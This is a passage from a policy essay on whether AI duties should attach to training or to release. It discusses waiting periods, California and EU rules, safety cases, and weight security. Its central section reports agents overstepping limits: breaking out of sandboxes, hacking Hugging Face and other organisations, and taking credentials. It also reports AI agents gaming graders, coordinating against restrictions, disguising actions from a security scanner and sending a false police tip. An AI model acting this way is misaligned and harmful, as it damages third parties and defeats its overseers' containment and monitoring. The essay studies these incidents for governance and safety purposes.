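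Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it may grow longer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that he considers it a small first step towards the legal limit.

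In an invented example, a developer finishes a new model every 120 days and uses each one to speed up its research. While it waits to use a new model, it must rely on the previous one. The table shows how much less research it does over the 120 days than it would with no wait, for waits of different lengths.

| Length of wait | If the new model makes research 20% faster | If the new model doubles the speed of research |
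|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2% less | 6% less |
| 60 days | 8% less | 25% less |
| 90 days | 13% less | 38% less |

With a 60-day wait and a model that doubles the speed of research, the developer does 60 days' worth of research during the wait and 120 days' worth in the 60 days after it. The total is 180 days' worth, compared with 240 without the wait. The rule slows research more when the new model is more useful, which is what Amodei wants from a control rod.

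But even with a 90-day wait, the developer in the right-hand column still does 25% more research than it would have done with the old model alone. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). On these numbers, Yoon is right about the wait. The power to block training under the fifth principle could do more, but its effect depends on thresholds that nobody has set.

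The rule would also need careful definitions. If the wait begins when training ends, a company might use a partly trained version for research beforehand. Some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, could count as either safety research or capability research. Anthropic's share prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping schedule of releases, so a regulator would have to decide when an updated version becomes a new model and starts a new waiting period.

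### California's law and the European code

Two sets of rules already cover internal use, in different ways. One of them, California's Senate Bill 53, requires a developer's published framework to cover the decision to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", and the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight.

These provisions make internal deployment a regulated stage, but they set no level of risk that a developer must stay below. The state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but not for having a framework that permits dangerous internal use, as long as the company described its approach honestly. The meaning of "extensively" is also open to dispute, since a small research team might do the company's most dangerous work. The law does not require a separate decision before training begins.

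California's law mostly requires developers to give an explanation, while the European Union's code of practice comes closer to an obligation at every stage. Under the code, a signatory must judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before it goes on developing, selling or using the model.

Suppose a developer plans never to release a model, but tests partway through training suggest that the model might escape its control. Senate Bill 53 would require the developer to follow its own framework and to send the state a summary of any assessment it made of the risk from internal use. The law would allow training to continue if the framework did. A company following the European code could not continue training until it had made the risk acceptable.

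The European condition is less strict than it looks because each company defines its own levels of acceptable risk. The code is also a way of complying with the AI Act, which mainly governs models that companies put on the European market. The Act's preamble indicates that its duties for models should not apply to some purely internal uses. A developer that used its strongest model only internally might therefore argue that the Act does not cover that model, even if the code applies to its other models.

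A company can divide development into finer steps than either set of rules does. A safety and security framework published by METR (2025) sets points throughout development and deployment that trigger either a quick or a full evaluation, with a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model.

California's approach may spread. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argues that how the state implements the law will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

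### Cost and delay

Reviews at every stage are expensive. Help Net Security reported that when OpenAI tightened the requirements for its training environments in August, the changes caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. Monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered. Many training and testing jobs stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic has also had "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

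Some of this expense comes from fixing weak security, which a security obligation would have required anyway. The reviews, however, are a recurring expense. A developer may have many runs under way at once, and if each needs a safety case, a dissenting report and three signatures, the reviewers will either delay the research or start approving cases they have barely read. A developer could save the most thorough review for runs that are much larger than earlier ones or that give a model new kinds of access.

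*Same Song, New Ticker* also raises a problem of fairness. A company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market can afford government testing, embedded evaluators and a wait of 60 to 90 days. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs with much less money. Exempting it until it gets there would help, but it could then face all the requirements at once, when it first has a dangerous model.

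### Developers that assess themselves

Most of the evidence in these schemes comes from the company that wants to proceed, and this arrangement can fail. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times story, reports that months before the July incident, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to keep the models' release on schedule, and the employees said the company added no new protections. OpenAI said it takes such reports seriously.

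OpenAI's September procedure would at least have put such a warning in a document that the training team had to answer. But the executives who hold vetoes work for the same company and face the same pressure to release models. Anthropic's arrangement has the same weakness. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety framework, approves the risk assessments before larger training runs, and no outsider checks whether staff observe the 14-day wait.

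Embedded evaluators could help. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, which will start by examining alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. One, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains the limits on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to conceal a bad result, but they don't let the evaluators stop a training run.

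It isn't obvious that every assessment should be able to stop a training run. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for public risk reports on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks, but the reports don't block either one, whatever they conclude. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic considers this an advantage because staff can write more honestly when a bad finding doesn't automatically halt their colleagues' work. The same reasoning would apply to Amodei's proposed law, since a company would know that a frank assessment might stop its training run. An assessment that can block a run therefore needs to be written by someone who doesn't work for the company.

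The commentary also mentions a 30-day deadline for updating the report after Anthropic creates a new internal model. If that deadline still applies, a model could finish its 14-day wait and begin helping to build its successor before the update is due.

A legal requirement would not by itself make the reports reliable. Responding to Amodei's essay, TheZvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company could not manipulate. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with Senate Bill 53 and kept its own policy separate. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, questions whether Anthropic will support the law Amodei describes. The only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Bullock's objection concerns Anthropic's sincerity,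 and the five principles could still be sound if the company failed to campaign for them.

### Safety cases without established methods

Even an honest developer may be unable to produce the evidence. OpenAI calls a true safety case an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the safety case to a decision to deploy a system in a given context. That approach fits a training run badly because the system changes throughout the run, so the argument has to cover models that do not exist when the reviewers sign it.

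Anthropic's August risk report shows how far such arguments are from engineering standards. It has the right general form, with numbered claims that support one another, but the claims use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One is that the company's training processes were "somewhat unlikely" to have produced a hidden, pervasive misalignment. An aviation regulator would not certify an aircraft if a fatal design fault were only "somewhat unlikely". The report also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it gets larger.

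Thezvi makes a related criticism of OpenAI's guidelines, which list known problems and ask for a safeguard against each. A very capable model might find a way to cause harm that is not on the list. Thezvi thinks carrying out every item would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Regulators who took the standard literally would have to refuse every frontier run, which would turn the third view into a ban. If they instead accepted the best argument available, they might approve runs that nobody knows to be safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, expect the second result. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so judging models case by case would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

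A weak safety case can still be useful if reviewers treat it as grounds for limited permission. They might approve a training run up to a certain size, without internet access, and ask for a new case before the run continues. The developer would then gather evidence from a model that could do little harm before training a stronger one. This works only if dangerous abilities appear gradually enough for the tests between steps to catch them.

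## Whether a model can do serious harm before release

The case for concentrating duties on release assumes that an unreleased model is nearly harmless unless somebody steals it. In the invented calculation, this assumption was the 0.1% chance that a model causes a catastrophe by itself before release. Developers wrote most of their frameworks with little evidence about how likely this is. Some evidence came in 2026, when models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were training, testing or using internally acted without permission on other organisations' computers.

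### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company later paused staff access to this long-running model because of unwanted behaviour.

On 20 July OpenAI described one test in which the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only to the company's internal Slack. The public benchmark's instructions were to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions that blocked its access to the outside network, then posted its result publicly. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record entries used the idea.

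In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised what it was doing and told the user about the disguise.

These incidents did almost no damage. The GitHub post would have been far more serious if the result had been a company secret or a method for making a weapon, because OpenAI could not have made people forget what they had read.

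### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much more serious incident had begun by then. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started reinforcement learning in May and June on several research models that it never planned to release. The training software ran many copies of a model at once, called agents, each with its own task. In many tasks, the agents were not supposed to communicate with each other or reach the internet. On 12 May one agent left a note for others in a shared internal service, and on 26 May another reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know how much the agents were communicating. On 4 July the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing.

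The tests measured how well models could attack software. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Over the next few days they broke into an application that a customer ran on Modal, an AI cloud platform, and then into Hugging Face. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

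Most of the agents ran on a single internal model. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that OpenAI had begun offering to a few partners in June. These agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. By then nearly eight weeks had passed since an agent first reached the internet. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions from a campaign of roughly four and a half days. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

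Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But he later told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

The break-in happened during testing, but training was part of the cause. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that agents had probed the limits of their environment increasingly often during the run, and that training had rewarded them for it. Unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. A safety review at release would have come too late to correct this, and a model that OpenAI never planned to release would not have had one.

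### Claude on other people's systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had accessed three organisations' systems without authorisation. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the incidents went back to April, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

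Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave it a live connection. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, in which a model still in development hacked a third party's system after a testing company made a configuration error.

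The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online during the institute's testing. According to OpenAI, the institute identified 19 events in which models exceeded the permitted scope of an evaluation that began on 25 July. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another developer's models. The instructions had listed several systems as out of bounds.

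Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases, some of them on US government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation, and that others reached public data without paying the required fee. On 18 July, while practising on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found out on 28 September, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

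### Astra and the August pause

On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra did. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that it had to guard against criminals misusing the model and against the model taking harmful actions on its own, and that the second danger applies to internal development as well as release.

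After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and used smaller runs in the meantime to check its safeguards. Other research and product work continued. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety concerns.

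OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its own work. Before July it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. The tests that led to the break-in had no such monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for all training and testing in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that an urgent alert is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed, so a company that uses 1,000 chips to run its agents needs about 200 more to monitor them.

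### A model in training reaches the internet

The new protections failed within weeks. On 20 September an internal research model was training on a search task, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It had to identify a person from clues in a blog post. When its searches failed, the model guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. When that also failed, it looked for and found a way onto the live internet.

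The consequences were trivial. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the model contacted a public chatbot, which told it that the capital of France is Paris. The model then sent 18 more questions, most of which included clues from its task. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones.

OpenAI's safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring raised an alert, but the expected automatic stop did not happen, and staff were unsure whether to stop the run themselves. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The model had behaved this way even though the training software was already penalising it for doing so.

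OpenAI abandoned training of that model and paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing separate incidents from the summer, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

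Training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet. OpenAI had used its own models to attack the training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection, Business Standard reported. The company repaired the flaws and tightened the network restrictions. But on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to CNA's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

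### How often models break out

Serious incidents occur in a small share of what the companies run. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, involved unauthorised access. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious as the four known cases.

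Developers do so many runs that even a low rate per run can produce many incidents. At 1 in 23,500, a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. The rate also varies widely between situations. In the July tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the break-in. Agents that worked longest on a task were also the most likely to misbehave.

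Safeguards make an even larger difference. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding systems during such tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the software and instructions that come with ChatGPT. In another test based on the break-in, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks and a tempting way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. The Astra result is encouraging, but the test covered one kind of temptation that OpenAI already knew about, and the September model found a different kind less than three weeks after OpenAI published the test.

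A model may be more dangerous before release than after, because customers get the version with the most protection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Its developer may also turn off safeguards to test it.

There may also be more incidents than those known. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and the company took ten weeks to find the false police tip. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The companies found most of these cases only because they reviewed old records after the Hugging Face break-in.

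### How much harm they did

The known damage is small compared with the catastrophes that frameworks address. Experts told Forlini that the computation OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The total cost was higher because Hugging Face also had to investigate and repair its own systems. Still, the total would have to be more than 10,000 times the upper estimate to reach the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage mentioned in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

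The agents could have done much more damage than they did. They had administrator-level control over several groups of servers at Hugging Face, where many developers download models. An agent that used this access to tamper with those models could have harmed people who had never dealt with OpenAI. The agents didn't do this because they were looking for test answers and had no use for sabotage, not because security stopped them.

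The risk from a model acting by itself is the chance that it breaks out multiplied by the chance that a break-out leads to catastrophe. If a model is certain to break out at some point, the invented calculation's original estimate of 0.1% implies that 1 break-out in 1,000 ends in catastrophe, and the higher estimate of 2% implies 1 in 50. With ten break-outs, the chance of no catastrophe is 99% at the lower rate and 82% at the higher one. A year of small incidents is therefore roughly what both sides would have predicted, so it does little to show which estimate is right.

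The incidents show that a model can get out of a sandbox, so anyone who still believes the 0.1% figure has to rely on better containment or on models having no reason to do serious harm.

### The models' aims

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a high score on a test in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Many already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking for days because they had read about the test online and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the proper method. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

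This is poor evidence that the models planned to escape human control. Dubach argues that 17,600 actions do not make a "rogue AI", and that people should separate what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed. OpenAI's account does not describe any agent copying its own weights out of the company.

Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as cheating. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. Some researchers expect misaligned models to seek such access because it is useful for almost any goal. Another agent recognised that running its code on Hugging Face would be unauthorised and stopped, but went ahead after a second agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

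Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The same model could therefore respect a limit in one run and ignore it in another. Inconsistent restraint is better than none, but a developer running thousands of agents cannot rely on it, because one failure can be enough to cause harm.

Anthropic's four break-ins are weaker evidence about Claude's aims, because its instructions had told it that the systems were simulated. A model that attacks a practice target is doing what its testers asked. This explanation does not apply to the British tests, where the instructions put certain systems out of bounds, or to the October cases on ordinary websites. Anthropic attributes most of those to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic does not think Claude was trying to deceive the Philadelphia police,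 since the model seemed to be filling in the form with example text.

Much of the evidence about aims comes from the reasoning that models write as they work. Forlini notes that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual goals, as researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have shown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to lie in their reasoning. In July the agents wrote openly that their actions were probably unauthorised, so they do not seem to have been hiding much. A model that did hide its aims would leave no such record, and investigators might mistake its behaviour for cheating too.

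A capable model can do harm without aiming to. A model that breaks into a hospital's network to find a test answer could shut down the same equipment as one that is trying to hurt patients.

### Whether better security is enough

Critics of release-focused duties can point to the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI never intended to release it, so release obligations would not have applied. Security obligations would not have helped much either, because the attack started inside the company.

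One clause in OpenAI's framework came closer, requiring safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber ability. GPT-5.6 Sol was at that level, and the main internal model was of similar scale. But both were being tested, and testing may not count as internal deployment, so the most dangerous activity in the company may have been outside both sets of duties.

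Release obligations may have added to the danger. To decide what safeguards a release needs, a developer has to find out how well the model can hack, which it does by switching off safeguards and giving the model something to attack. Most of the serious break-ins of 2026 happened during such tests. A framework that requires these tests should also include rules for containing them.

The opposite view is that the damage was small and better security around training would have prevented it. OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's four cases depended on a connection that should not have existed. If these faults can be fixed, there is little reason to give up the benefits of training powerful models. OpenAI's pauses fit this view, since the company stopped for two weeks in the summer and about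 a week in the autumn, made repairs and resumed.

The September incident counts against this reading because it happened after the first round of repairs. The vulnerabilities that METR and Redwood announced in October suggest that the second round was incomplete too. OpenAI has concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. But September went much better than July. A monitor detected the problem the same day, and the model gained only some answers from a chatbot.

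Better security is a convincing remedy for the incidents so far, but requiring it before a run may continue is itself a training obligation. OpenAI imposed such an obligation on itself when it held back its largest run in August. The incidents support conditions on training much more strongly than they support a compute cap or a ban, because they are not evidence that a large run in a well-isolated environment is as dangerous as the runs that went wrong. They also don't weaken the case for release obligations as protection against harm by customers, who played no part in them.

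Isolating a model from the internet during training also postpones some of the risk. OpenAI sells agents that browse websites and use apps, and it now trains them on stored copies of the web. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, this will continue until safeguards "justify broader internet access", though OpenAI has not explained what that would take. A model trained this way may first access the live internet when employees start using the model, so the review before internal deployment has to establish how it will behave there.

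## Whether model weights can be kept from theft

Weight security protects a model from theft, which is a separate problem from keeping the model inside its sandbox. The argument for tying obligations to release depends on weight security, because that argument allows a company to hold a dangerous model only as long as nobody else can get a copy.

### What a thief gets

Someone who copies a model's weights escapes every release safeguard. The cybersecurity blog rud.is (2026) notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is public and has broader classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests), while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5.

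Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. RAND, the research institute whose security scale Google DeepMind uses, interviewed more than 30 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or under $7 for a million words. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The duty to protect them has to begin with the first dangerous checkpoint, because a thief needs only one copy and improving security later cannot undo the theft. An early checkpoint may even be more useful to an attacker than the finished model, since the developer has not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. Developers test only at intervals and cannot tell exactly when a model becomes dangerous, so they need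 to have protection in place before then.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defines each security level by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. For each level, the table gives examples of the measures added and shows which developers' standards come closest.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures | Closest developer standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs | None |
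| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | Google DeepMind's "2+" for weapons and cyber thresholds, which adds some Level 3 attackers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, corporate spies, insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, two independent layers of security | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers | Google DeepMind's highest AI research threshold; G42's top level |
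| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers | None |

The same state can be a Level 4 or a Level 5 attacker, depending on how much priority it gives to stealing the model. Leading state hackers can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but even the most capable states give top priority to only a handful. A company whose models become more valuable may therefore need Level 5 security against a state that Level 4 security used to stop.

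Independent layers of security matter because their effects multiply. If each layer stops half the attempts that reach it, two layers let through 25%, four about 6% and eight about 0.4%. But an employee with wide access may be able to bypass several layers at once, in which case those layers are not independent.

### ASL-3 security in practice

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's latest revision, reports that on the security side the company put particular effort into limiting how fast data can leave its systems. Frontier weights can take up terabytes, so this limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file in about half an hour at one gigabyte a second,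 but would need 23 days at one megabyte a second.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought these limits were very useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Karnofsky thinks they are probably worthwhile overall, but worries that concentrating on weights led Anthropic to neglect many smaller improvements that protect against a wider range of attacks. Mathur reports that Anthropic has since found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

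Anthropic's staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 was supposed to achieve. Some thought it should stop even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights, a goal Karnofsky calls unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably meets that lower standard.

RAND's Level 3 does include insiders, so a company could meet a lenient reading of ASL-3 and still fall short of Level 3. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3. The ratings came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

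Other evidence makes the ratings credible. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, said openly that the companies were "not even fully" at Level 3. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers in its August risk report. In the replies quoted by ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), neither company disputed the rating. Anthropic called for more investment and cooperation with government, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

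### The gap to Levels 4 and 5

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would have to protect its weights from state-backed thieves once its models reached the next danger thresholds. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps ASL-3 as the company's own plan but makes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" a recommendation for the whole industry, because Anthropic would not commit to it alone. Williams and Freund conclude in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company weakened its future security commitments without lowering its existing protections.

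The Level 4 recommendation applies to models that could help expert teams create new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic instead promised "moonshot" research on security.

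Level 5 is further away. RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Karnofsky quoted that judgement in February 2026 and added that the necessary measures seem incompatible in the near term with developing AI quickly.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists 43 controls and sets a target of reaching Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a Level 5 facility for running finished models, with limited connections and fixed software. Those conditions would suit running a finished model better than training one, because engineers constantly change the software during training.

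An April 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government, warned that developers might be unable to make dozens of older data centres secure enough, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*.

Security experts disagree about how well model weights can be protected. Some of those RAND interviewed thought RAND's Level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a highest-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

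### Thefts, leaks and insiders

The Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, as ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* points out. RAND, however, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Gladstone AI's researchers also heard of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property, though TIME does not specify whether that included weights.

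The lack of known thefts from OpenAI and Anthropic is only weak evidence that their weights are safe. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and advanced intruders often stay hidden for years.

A case from early 2026 shows that insiders can also bypass safeguards without stealing weights. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors used the model outside their assigned work. Anthropic's own monitoring had not detected the problem, and the company contained it within 90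 minutes of an outside tip.

A capable model could make an insider more dangerous. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* suggests that a malicious employee could direct a well-behaved model to send its own weights to a foreign government.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without having its weights by sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models.

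Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, but release safeguards can help. If a classifier blocks questions about making viruses, someone copying the model gets no answers on that subject to train on. Hacking skills are harder to protect because they also appear in ordinary programming answers. A developer can also keep customers from distilling a model by never releasing it, so this risk fits the case for release obligations well. The law Amodei proposed in June would require developers to have a way to report distillation attacks to a government agency.

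Competitors can also steal the methods used to train a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to do so and notes that a short conversation may be enough to pass on some training methods. A rival with enough chips could then train a similar model without stealing the original weights.

### Publishing the weights

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and RAND notes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. The review before publication is therefore the developer's last chance to prevent misuse. It should include tests of the model with its refusals removed and allow for improvements that others may make later.

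A developer that plans to publish still needs security during training, because until the tests are finished it may have to change its mind.

These risks don't justify a ban on all open-weight models. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it had never advocated such a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

### How much time security buys

Mathur reports that Amodei puts Chinese models generally six to twelve months behind American ones. Several Chinese developers publish their weights. If an open model matches a company's secret model after nine months, stealing the secret model gives a thief an advantage only during those nine months. At the 2% annual chance of theft in the earlier invented example, the chance of theft is about 1.5% over nine months, compared with almost 10% over five years. Security that eventually fails can therefore still prevent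 most of the harm that theft would add.

But the danger remains after nine months, because the open model then gives everyone the same ability. The delay only gives society time to prepare. Nine months is long enough to fix many software flaws, but developing a vaccine and protecting a whole population may take much longer. Theft could also shorten the delay, since a thief could publish the weights or use them to build a better model.

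The company also cannot relax its security after nine months. If it finishes a new model every four months, it always has weights well ahead of the open ones.

### If states can steal the weights

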